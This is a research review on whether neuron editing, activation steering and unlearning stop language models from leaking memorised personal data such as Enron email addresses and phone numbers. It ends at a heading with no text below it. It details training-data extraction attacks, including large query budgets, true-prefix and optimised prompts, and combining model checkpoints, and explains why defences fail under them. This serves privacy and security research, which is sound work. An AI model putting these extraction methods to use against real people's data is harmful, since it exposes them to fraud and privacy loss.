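# Do neuron editing, activation steering and unlearning protect private data against strong adversaries?

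## Memorised personal data and the three kinds of defence

Language models learn from very large collections of text, which usually contain personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. The models can sometimes reproduce this information exactly. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on emails from the Enron Corporation. They then prompted it with unfinished sentences such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is", using 3,300 names in four phrasings each. The model gave the right address for 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts, or about 680. When they altered the model's internal activity as it generated text, the rate fell to 0.0%, and its scores on general question-answering tests barely changed.

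Does editing a model's neurons, steering its activations or making it unlearn chosen data stop it from outputting PII? Do these defences still work against someone who can draw thousands of outputs, knows which defence is in place, or has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers set by training)?

Studies in this area often use the Enron emails. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released them while investigating the company, and the collection holds over 500,000 emails from 158 users, according to *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The emails are real correspondence containing social security and credit card numbers, and because they are public, researchers can publish tests on them. However, some models have already been trained on the emails before anyone fine-tunes them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) therefore first ran its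 prompts on the untouched models to make sure that they did not already produce the addresses.

### Memorisation

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce specific text from its training data. It occurs because training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and a model that had memorised all of that text would get a perfect score.

Language models can memorise personal data even when they do about as well on new text as on their training text. For some years many researchers assumed that large models did not, until two papers showed otherwise. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained small language models on the mail of individual Enron employees and recovered three of the ten social security and credit card numbers that they tested. Of the remedies they tried, only differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record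 can change the result of training, removed the effect, and it made the models somewhat less accurate. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, without access to its weights. They generated a large pool of text, picked 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and found that over 600 were word-for-word training text. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2's error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, so a small average difference does not rule out memorisation of individual passages.

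*Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, a survey by Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), reports that memorisation grows with model size, prompt length and the number of times a text appears in the training set. Fine-tuning is a particular worry because the datasets are small and training often goes over them several times. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning increased models' confidence in the PII in their fine-tuning data. In models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, however, it did not consistently increase the number of items that the paper's tests could extract.

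A correct email address in the output does not prove that the model memorised it. Many addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a common domain, so a model can put one together from the name in the prompt. In one experiment in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), a 13-billion-parameter model produced 307 correct addresses. Of these, 273 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign closely matched cues in the prompt. Some of the 5.15% in the Enron case may also be guesses, since every prompt there contained a name.

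But guesswork can hardly explain everything. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test on GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data include the Enron emails. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an empty email header, which gave it no name to base a guess on, and counted only addresses they could find in the training data. The model produced an average of 374 different such addresses over three runs.

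Tests also differ in how much of the training text they give the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A text is *discoverably* memorised if the model continues it correctly when given the exact words that precede it in the training data. It is *extractably* memorised if an attacker who has never seen the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Someone who owns the training set can measure discoverable memorisation fairly easily. Extractable memorisation is closer to what a stranger can do, and the Karen Arnold prompt is a test of it because it uses a name and no training text.

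An exact prefix can miss memorised text that other prompts reveal. Nasr and colleagues compared the exact-prefix test with an extraction attack, an attempt to obtain training data from the model, on 16,647 training sequences, again using GPT-J-6B. The exact-prefix test found 5,010 of them. The attack found 2,417 after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens from unrelated prompts. Only 1,799 sequences were in both groups, so the attack found little more than a third of what the exact prefix revealed, but it also found 618 sequences that the exact prefix had missed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the misses come from how the words for the exact-prefix test were chosen.

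### From probabilities to text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2), adds one token to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole address is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If an address takes eight tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole address has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

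There are two main ways to choose the token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer varies. Users often adjust sampling by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, or by using top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most likely tokens. In the eight-token example, greedy decoding gives the address every time and plain sampling gives it about one time in six.

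A test that uses greedy decoding can classify a text as not memorised even when an attacker could easily extract it. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave an open research model, Pythia 12B, the first 50 tokens of a training text and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the passage diverged from the original. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step reproduced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

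Frikha and colleagues do not state which decoding method they used to get the 0.0% in the opening case. If it was greedy decoding, a defence could reach 0.0% just by moving one token of each address from the model's first choice to its second. The result would then be weaker evidence of protection the larger an attacker's query budget (the number of outputs they can draw).

A measure called *exposure* avoids the problem by looking at probabilities instead of outputs. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer*. One lists every value that the secret could have had, sorts the list by the probability that the model gives to each, and notes the rank of the true one:

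exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it is about 19.9 bits. Halfway down the list it is 1 bit, the typical score for a number that was not in the training data. Each lost bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list. A defence that lowers exposure from 29.9 to 23.9 bits therefore moves the secret from first place to 64th, where an attacker can still find it by checking 64 numbers.

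The paper tested this by planting the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a set of financial news. After training, the planted number ranked first among the billion candidates, which is the maximum exposure, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" would still have failed at the first digit, because the most likely first digit was 0.

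*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the same formula, but points out that the values depend on the set of candidates. A four-digit code can never score above 13.3 bits, however well the model has memorised it. Email addresses and names also lack the complete list of alternatives that phone numbers have. Wu and colleagues, for instance, use exposure for phone numbers but another score for names.

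### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to it. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and its vector has 768 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

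Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update in one line, which in words is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

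The MLP output is itself a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where each term is one neuron. The vector v is the neuron's output vector, which sits in the weights and never changes after training. The number m is its activation, which the layer computes afresh from the stream at every token. GPT-2's smallest version has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or about 36,000 altogether. Newer models compute the activations in a more elaborate way, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reads their neurons in the same manner, each with an output vector of its own.

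Because contributions to a token's score add up, one can calculate what a single neuron contributes. If its output vector points in the direction of some token, a positive activation raises that token's score, and a larger activation raises it more. A defender can set the activation to zero, which removes that neuron's term from the layer's sum. But thousands of other neurons and attention also contribute to the token's score, and their contributions may be enough to keep it ranked first.

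### Three ways to intervene after training

Developers can remove PII from the data before training, or train under differential privacy. Often, though, they discover only after training that the model has memorised PII, and retraining from scratch would cost too much. Neuron editing, activation steering and unlearning are meant for that situation.

*Neuron editing* changes or disables the neurons or connections that seem responsible for an output. In DEPN, Wu and colleagues raise a neuron's activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value and add up how strongly the probability of a private text responds at each step. They repeat this across the neurons and switch off those with the highest totals. Setting a neuron's output vector to zero in the weights has the same effect as switching it off, so a defender can make the edit permanent and release the edited model. The search requires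 the private text and a context in which the model produces it, so a company can't use it to find the neurons behind a phone number it doesn't know its model has memorised.

*Activation steering* adds a vector to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model generates text, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual method as collecting activations under two contrasting conditions and taking the difference between their averages. One of the variants that Frikha and colleagues tested does this with 20,976 passages that contain an email address and as many that do not. They apply the vector to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features (65,536 in their case), few of which are active at once. The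 defender needs examples of the *type* of data to suppress but need not know any particular address, so the method could in principle protect people the defender has never heard of. However, the memorised text stays in the weights, and the protection lasts only as long as the defender controls how the model runs. Marchyok and colleagues also doubt that the method suits PII, because ordinary prompts seldom elicit any and leakage has no obvious opposite to contrast it with. The Enron figures suggest that it works well enough to suppress addresses, at least on one fixed set of prompts.

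*Unlearning* changes a trained model's weights, usually through a short round of further training, so that the model behaves as if chosen data, the *forget set*, had not been in its training set. A simple version runs training in reverse on the forget set, making that text less probable, while ordinary training on other text keeps the model useful. The defender needs the forget set and normally a sample of data to preserve. Unlearning has a more ambitious aim than the other two defences, because the result should match the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Checking this match directly for a large model would require an expensive second training run, so tests of unlearning rely on substitutes.

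Not all of these methods rely on interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. In the strict sense, a defence is interpretability-based if it first identifies an internal part that carries the private information, such as a neuron, a feature or a direction in the residual stream, and then acts on that part. Neuron editing does this, as does the kind of steering that Frikha and colleagues use. Many unlearning methods instead change all the weights at once and measure only the resulting text, without locating the data. A few do locate the relevant weights before changing them, and these are very similar to neuron editing.

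## What makes an adversary strong, and what extra queries buy

The Enron test that ended at 0.0% used four prompts per person, and each prompt gave the model little more than a name. A determined attacker looking for an address could do far more. Studies differ widely in what they allow the attacker to do, which is one reason their leakage rates range from under 1% to over 70%.

### Five dimensions of strength

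An attacker's *access* may be black-box (seeing only the model's outputs) or white-box (holding the weights and reading the activations). Black-box attackers differ in what they see. The attacker in *On the Privacy of LLMs* reads only the generated text, whereas the one in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) also sees the probability of every possible next token. With probabilities, an attacker can rank candidate secrets instead of waiting for one to appear in the text.

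*Prior knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the training data beforehand. It might be only a name, or the addresses of other people in the same data, or the exact words that come before the secret (the true prefix). *PII-Compass* (2024) tried over 100 handwritten and generated prompts and got the correct PII in less than 1% of cases, while a single query with the true prefix got up to 6%. Few strangers would have the true prefix, but someone with a redacted copy of the document would.

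The attacker's *query budget* also matters. Published tests range from one output per person to a million or more in total.

*Adaptation* means knowing which defence is in place and designing the attack around it. For example, if a defender has tuned a steering vector on four phrasings of a question, an attacker who knows this will try a different one.

Attackers also differ in whether they can check a guess. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can verify phone and credit card numbers outside the model, so getting the right number after several attempts is as good as getting it immediately.

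An attacker can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tested attackers with different access and knowledge on GPT-J-6B. One attacker held the weights and knew the email addresses of 64 other people, and used both to train a string of input vectors that prompted the model to output addresses. This attacker extracted 21.7% of the target addresses with 164 queries per person. Another saw only text but had each person's true prefix, and extracted 39.0% with 256 queries. Nakka and colleagues warn against ranking the attacks by these figures because the set-ups differ in many ways, but holding the weights evidently did not make up for lacking the prefix.

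Extra knowledge does not always help, though. *On the Privacy of LLMs* compared its blank email header with the first twelve words of real training emails. On GPT-J-6B, the real text produced an average of 413 real addresses per run and the header produced 374, a difference that could easily be chance. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the header produced more, with 263 against 184. The real text had a clear advantage only for phone numbers on GPT-J-6B, with 180 against 76.

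### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that each output has a probability p of containing a particular secret. The chance that one output does not contain it is 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, the chance that none of n outputs contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this gives:

| Samples (n) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
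| 21 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 200,000 | practically 100% |

At 200,000 samples, the chance of seeing no leak is about one in 10⁸⁷. A tester who draws 21 outputs from this model will see no leak 98% of the time, while an attacker who draws 1,000 will probably get the secret.

When p is small, dividing it by 100 multiplies the number of samples an attacker needs by about 100. A defence that cuts p from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore raises the average number of samples needed from 10 to 1,000. To keep the chance of a leak below 1% across 200,000 samples, a defence would have to reduce p to about one in 20 million.

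The formula assumes that every output is a fresh draw with the same p. Under greedy decoding, repeating the prompt gives the attacker nothing new. If the attacker changes the prompt, each prompt has its own p, and the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. If the attacker uses earlier successes to write better prompts, p rises as the attack continues.

An average leakage rate over many people isn't enough to predict how leakage will grow with more queries. Suppose a test on 1,000 people finds that 0.1% of outputs leak an address. If every person's address has the same 0.001 probability of leaking per output, then 1,000 samples per person will expose about 632 people. If the model always gives one person's address and never anyone else's, the average is still 0.1%, but the same number of samples will expose only that person. Real models lie somewhere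 in between, so evaluators have to measure leakage at several query budgets or estimate the probability for each secret separately.

### Memorisation as a count and a probability

Hayes and colleagues turned the formula into a definition. A training text is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if an attacker who gives the model the true prefix and samples n times has a probability of at least p of getting the exact continuation at least once. In their notation p is the chance of success over all n samples, and p_z is the chance for a single sample. The condition is then 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which rearranges to

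n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

A text with p_z = 0.001 needs 693 samples for an even chance of extraction and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

Anyone who can read the token probabilities can calculate p_z from one pass through the text by multiplying them together, without drawing thousands of samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the predicted and observed probabilities matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same calculation in its study of models that do not have to generate text from left to right.

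In a test on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With enough queries, sampling from the 40 most likely tokens extracted up to 9.04%, nearly seven times as many. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Extraction has a ceiling because if even one token in a passage falls outside the top 40, no number of queries will produce that passage from the same prompt and settings, although a different prompt might.

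Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk, since it may always reproduce a passage that sampling would rarely produce. On Pythia 2.8B, an attacker needed more than 17 samples to match the greedy extraction rate with a 50% chance of extracting each passage, and more than 169 to match it with near certainty.

The two measures can also rank models' safety differently, which is a more serious problem for anyone comparing defences. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling at every budget. A greedy test could likewise make the weaker of two defences look stronger.

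Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training, which tests whether a model would eventually produce any text given enough queries. After 500,000 queries, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages, so extraction with large query budgets mostly reflected memorisation. However, the passages were 50 tokens long, and an email address of about ten tokens is much easier to produce by chance, especially if it contains the person's name.

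### Repeating, varying and learning

PII-Scope applies large budgets to PII itself. Nakka and colleagues began with a standard list of 3,333 people from the Enron emails and found that they shared just 404 email domains, so an attacker who had seen a few addresses could guess many others. They cut the list until each person had a different domain, set 64 people aside as the attacker's prior knowledge, and tested the remaining 308. A person counted as exposed if the correct address appeared in any of the outputs. These are the results for GPT-J-6B before any fine-tuning:

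| What the attacker has | Queries per person | Best single query | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| The name and 64 other people's addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| The name, 64 other people's addresses and the weights | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% |
| The name and 64 other people's true prefixes | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% |
| The person's own true prefix | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% |

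The attacker with only a name used four phrasings, including the Karen Arnold prompt, and sampled 64 answers to each. The paper's claim that many queries can increase extraction fivefold is based on the rise from 2.6% to 14.0%. This slightly overstates the gain, because the best phrasing reached 3.9% in the paper's own single-query tests, and 14.0% is about 3.6 times that.

The three attacks that used other people's data relied on greedy decoding and varied only the prompt, so all of their gain came from that variation. Models can be very sensitive to prompt changes. Adding five tokens of email punctuation before one prompt raised its success rate from 3.9% to 6.8%, and two well-chosen example addresses worked about as well as 32.

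Nakka and colleagues also tested an attacker who builds on earlier successes. After each of ten rounds, they added the extracted addresses to the attacker's examples and retrained the input vectors. Average extraction rose from 4.0–7.3%, depending on the phrasing, to 8.3–10.5%, with little gain after the fifth round. They call this attacker adaptive, but it adapts to earlier results, not to a defence. The attacker must also be able to check guesses, for example by sending an email and seeing whether it arrives.

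Phone numbers were harder to extract than email addresses. With 256 queries and only a name, the attacker got the numbers of two people out of 436 (0.5%). With the true prefix, the rate was 11.7%. Nakka and colleagues suggest that phone numbers were harder partly because they have no connection to their owners' names, so some of the success with email addresses probably came from guessing.

Fine-tuning raised extraction rates. After GPT-J-6B was fine-tuned for two passes over the Enron emails, the name-only attack extracted 58.1% of email addresses and 11.2% of phone numbers. The true-prefix attack extracted 73.1% of email addresses and 62.3% of phone numbers.

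The most relevant result for judging defences concerns scrubbing, which means removing PII from the data before training. Nakka and colleagues compared two versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, one fine-tuned on the original Enron emails and the other on scrubbed ones. With one name-only query per person, the highest leakage rates were 10.7% without scrubbing and 3.5% with it, so scrubbing seemed to cut leakage by two thirds. With 256 queries, the rates were 30.2% and 17.2%, a cut of 43%. Scrubbing still helped, but considerably less than the single-query results suggested. Nakka and colleagues say that research on privacy neurons, activation steering and unlearning has a similar weakness because it relies on simple prompts of this kind.

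### More models and better prompts

An attacker may have several models to query, since companies release their models in different sizes and update them. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) measures how much this helps, using 2,000 items of PII from the training data of the Pythia models. It prompts the models with the text before each item and counts a success if the item appears in the next 100 tokens. The best single model extracted 22.16% of the items. Five models of different sizes together extracted 30.97%, and checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of training together extracted 33.07%. Some of the extracted items may be names that were easy to guess from the surrounding text, for the single model as well as the combinations.

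The gain exists because a larger or later model usually memorises more overall but loses some items that a smaller or earlier one could reproduce. Longer prompts can also miss items that shorter ones recover. On ordinary training text, More and colleagues found passages that a short prefix extracted and a 500-token prefix did not. Removing duplicate passages from the training data lowered extraction, but an attacker who combined prompts and models could bring it back up to the level of the best single attack on the original data. If an attacker has already downloaded last year's model, applying editing or unlearning to this year's does not protect anything that the old one memorised.

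*Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who chooses prompts systematically. This attacker can query the target model and see its probabilities, but has neither its weights nor its fine-tuning data, so the researchers looked for good prompts on a substitute model whose training data they knew. They measured how much memorised PII each single-token prompt produced there, and selected 20 that produced a lot and led to different kinds of text. They then used these prompts to generate 200,000 texts from each of several small models fine-tuned on emails. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, revealed the most real addresses, 6,079, or about 8% of those in its Enron training set.

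On Phi-2, Keum and colleagues' optimised prompts found 347 more addresses than the strongest of four earlier attacks and 1,254 more than the weakest, which was their largest lead. On GPT-Neo, they found 2,513 addresses, only 36 more than the strongest earlier attack, which found 2,477. The new prompts mainly added addresses that the earlier attacks had missed. Combining them on GPT-Neo with that attack and another that found 1,393 addresses gave 3,250 different addresses.

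More queries brought diminishing returns. When Keum and colleagues went from 200,000 texts to a million on GPT-Neo, the number of addresses recovered rose from about 2,500 to about 4,000, a 1.6-fold gain from five times as many texts. Repetition in the training data probably explains much of this, because a large untargeted attack finds frequently repeated addresses early and rare ones slowly. Across all its runs, *On the Privacy of LLMs* recovered 26.9% of the email addresses that occurred at least 50 times in the training data, but only 3 of the 1,806 that occurred once.

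Neither PII-Scope nor Private Investigator adapted its attacks to the defences it tested. PII-Scope (Nakka and colleagues) used the same attacks on the scrubbed model as on the unscrubbed one. Private Investigator (Keum and colleagues) also kept its method unchanged for a GPT-Neo trained with differential privacy, where it found 111 addresses instead of 2,513. That model was also much worse at predicting text. An attacker who adapted to the defence might do better than these figures suggest.

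### Secrets among wrong answers

A large attack can also produce thousands of invented addresses, but these do not necessarily keep the real ones safe. *Precision* is the share of extracted items that are real, and *recall* is the share of real items that the attack extracts. In one test in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, of which 27 were in the training data, a precision of 1.7%. GPT-J-6B had a higher precision with the blank header, at 7.5%.

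Precision also tends to fall as the attacker samples more text. Lukas and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned on European Court of Human Rights cases. As the sample grew from 500,000 to 4 million tokens, precision fell from 50% to 30% while recall rose to 23%. They conclude that the lower precision makes a larger attack less damaging.

How much this protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. An *untargeted* attacker wants anybody's data. At a precision of 1.7%, they have to try about 60 addresses for each real one, which would be a small obstacle for someone sending fraudulent emails. A *targeted* attacker wants one person's data. After 256 queries about someone's phone number, they have at most 256 candidates to try, instead of ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. Patil and colleagues (2023) count an attack as successful if the secret is anywhere in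 such a limited set of candidates. Similarly, leak@k, a measure for unlearned models, covers k outputs instead of one.

The attacker can also use the model to sort the list. One attack by Lukas and colleagues starts from a sentence with a name blanked out. They sample candidates from the model, put each one into the gap, and keep the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. This correctly filled in up to ten times as many blanks as an earlier attack that took the model's greedy continuation. The attacker gets one answer without checking anything outside the model, but needs to see the token probabilities.

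Wrong answers protect best when the attacker can neither rank the candidates nor check them. For example, if a model links someone to twenty different illnesses about equally often, the attacker learns very little, even if one of them is correct. But the attacker can test email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. For these, a defence that only adds wrong answers makes the attack slower and means it takes more work.

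### Production models and the price of a query

Most of these experiments used small open models that had not been trained to refuse requests for personal data. There is less evidence on commercial models, but refusal training does not seem to remove memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 and extracted thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from each. The longest nearly word-for-word passages were 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. However, a famous novel appears in many places online, so these results are weak evidence about whether a phone number that appears once could be extracted.

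*Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning* tested open and closed models using prompts that contained examples, without fine-tuning the models or trying to break their safety training. It reports a 48.9% success rate for untargeted extraction, but that rate alone doesn't show what share of the people in the training data the attack exposed.

Cost is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Lukas and colleagues treated price as a constraint in 2023, when providers charged between $0.40 and $60 per million tokens. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists a price of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At that price, generating 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each, the scale of the Private Investigator attack, would cost about $512, not counting any reasoning before the answers. A targeted attack with 256 answers of the same length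 would cost about 66 cents.

Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries. In September 2024, OpenAI's lowest paid tier, at $5, allowed 500 queries a minute to GPT-4, according to More et al. At that speed, 200,000 queries take less than seven hours.

A stricter limit could reduce extraction considerably. Hayes and colleagues suggest estimating how many queries an attacker can make, ensuring that extraction would take more, and enforcing this with a rate limit. In their tests on Pythia 2.8B, almost no passages had a high chance of extraction within ten samples. But the limit has to apply to the total number of queries, not just their speed. With p = 0.001 and a limit of 100 queries a day, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting the secret within 30 days. A provider also can only limit queries that pass through its servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can sample as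 often as their hardware allows, or calculate the probability of each candidate directly.

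## Locating private data in neurons and circuits and switching them off

Once people have downloaded a model, only protection built into its weights can still work, and neuron editing can provide that. The argument for this defence has four premises:

1. The model stores each item of private data in a small number of components.
2. Attribution, a calculation of how much each component contributes to an output, finds those components.
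3. The model's other abilities survive when a developer disables them.
4. Disabling them stops the data from coming out by any route, and not only in response to the prompts that the developer tried.

The defence needs all four. An edit that ruins the model, for example, protects people only because nobody will use it.

### How DEPN finds and disables neurons

Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on BERT-base, an older Google model that fills gaps in text instead of continuing it. They fine-tuned the model, which has about 36,900 neurons, on the Enron emails and picked 20 phone numbers it had memorised. DEPN then works in three steps.

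*Scoring.* The developer gives the model the words around a private text. If β is a neuron's normal activation, the method's 20 steps run from β/20 up to β, and at each one it takes the slope of the text's probability:

score = (β/20) × (slope at β/20 + slope at 2β/20 + … + slope at β)

The result approximates how much the probability would fall if the developer switched off only that neuron. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.03 scores 0.06, or about six percentage points. The slope at the normal activation alone could be misleading, because the probability may already have levelled off there. For a text of several tokens, the method adds up the proportional change in each token's probability.

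Switching off each neuron in turn would be more direct, but it takes one run of the model per neuron, as Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) point out in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*. A gradient calculation gives the slopes for many neurons at once.

To select neurons by voting, the developer lists the neurons that score highest on each private sentence and picks those that appear on the most lists. For the 20 phone numbers, Wu and colleagues selected 200 neurons, or about 0.5% of the total.

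*Zeroing.* The developer sets the activations of the selected neurons to zero.

The whole procedure took 2.4% as long as fine-tuning. The table compares the edited model with three others. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Mean exposure of the phone numbers (bits) | Perplexity on other Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on Enron | 1.58 | 25.23 |
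| Trained on Enron | 15.74 | 3.07 |
| Trained on Enron, then edited with DEPN | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| Trained on Enron with differential privacy | 3.12 | 5.43 |

The edit lowered exposure by 5.96 bits, so an attacker who works down the model's ranking needs about 62 times as many guesses as before (2^5.96 ≈ 62). If the candidates are all possible ten-digit numbers, the edit moves the true number from about 183,000th place (15.74 bits of exposure) to about 11 millionth (9.78 bits). Differential privacy moves it down by another factor of 100, to roughly 1.15 billionth, but raises perplexity much more.

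The average combines very different results for common and rare numbers. For numbers that occurred at least ten times in the emails, average exposure fell from 23.15 bits to 15.59. Wu and colleagues count a number as memorised if its exposure is above 15, so this average was still in the memorised range after the edit.

DEPN also gets weaker as the list of secrets grows. With 100 phone numbers and 500 disabled neurons, mean exposure fell from 12.46 to 10.47 bits. With 1,000 numbers and 2,000 disabled neurons, it fell only from 8.32 to 8.03 bits, so an attacker would need about 22% more guesses, while perplexity rose to 3.81. DEPN might be useful to a company with a handful of known leaks, but would do very little for one whose model has memorised thousands of numbers.

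### Do a few components hold the data?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, searched for the relevant neurons by training instead of attribution. They kept the model's weights fixed and multiplied each neuron's activation by a mask, a number from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They trained the masks to make the PII less probable while keeping the text as a whole as probable as before, with a penalty on the number of disabled neurons to keep the set small. Training needs a gradient, which a plain on/off switch doesn't provide, so they drew each mask from a distribution that usually gives a value near 0 or 1 but can shift gradually between them.

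On a set of court cases, disabling about 3.5% of the neurons brought the model's accuracy on PII close to zero. In a model with tens of thousands of neurons, that is still more than a thousand. Accuracy on other text began to fall once the share passed 2%, so some of the disabled neurons were evidently not specific to PII.

For their main tests, Chen and colleagues therefore chose a compromise. GPT-Neo 1.3B's accuracy in predicting Enron PII tokens fell from 52.2% to 17.7%, and its accuracy on other text from 67.1% to 63.2%. The neurons were mostly in the MLPs and spread almost evenly across the layers.

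The most striking evidence for localisation comes from Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Using saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, they calculated how much each parameter's updates had lowered the model's error on 64 memorised passages, then set the most influential parameters to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing 20 in every million eligible parameters stopped the model from reciting any of the passages and hardly changed its error on other text.

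Eichin and colleagues achieved nearly the same effect by disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) in the first layer of that model, which left only 6 of the 64 passages extractable. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, however, no single head they tried had this effect.

These results are weaker evidence that the data was gone than they appear to be. Eichin and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if greedy decoding reproduced 32 tokens exactly, so an edit that changed a single token counted as a success. They also found that 10–20% of the passages already listed as memorised failed this test before any edit, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. And they tested the edit on the same passages they had used to choose the parameters.

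One attention head can hardly store dozens of unrelated passages. It more likely performs a step that reciting any passage requires. If so, disabling it blocks one way of retrieving the text but leaves the text stored in other weights.

Other work suggests that long memorised passages have no single location. According to the summary in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that certain tokens in the prompt trigger word-for-word recall. The model's lower layers encode some of the important later words at those positions, and its general language ability fills in the rest. The memory is therefore spread over many triggers and mixed with skills the developer wants to keep.

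*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) likewise concludes that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed, in line with work by Hase and colleagues (2023). It did trace some recitation-related directions in the weights to particular early and late layers.

A phone number may be easier to localise than a paragraph, since general language ability doesn't help a model fill in missing digits. An email address is partly guessable, so it probably falls somewhere in between. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) found separate neurons for memorising and generalising, but its memorised data were fixed input-output pairs that the researchers had added. Real PII appears in more varied contexts, so the neurons that memorise it may not separate as clearly from the rest.

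### Does attribution find the right ones?

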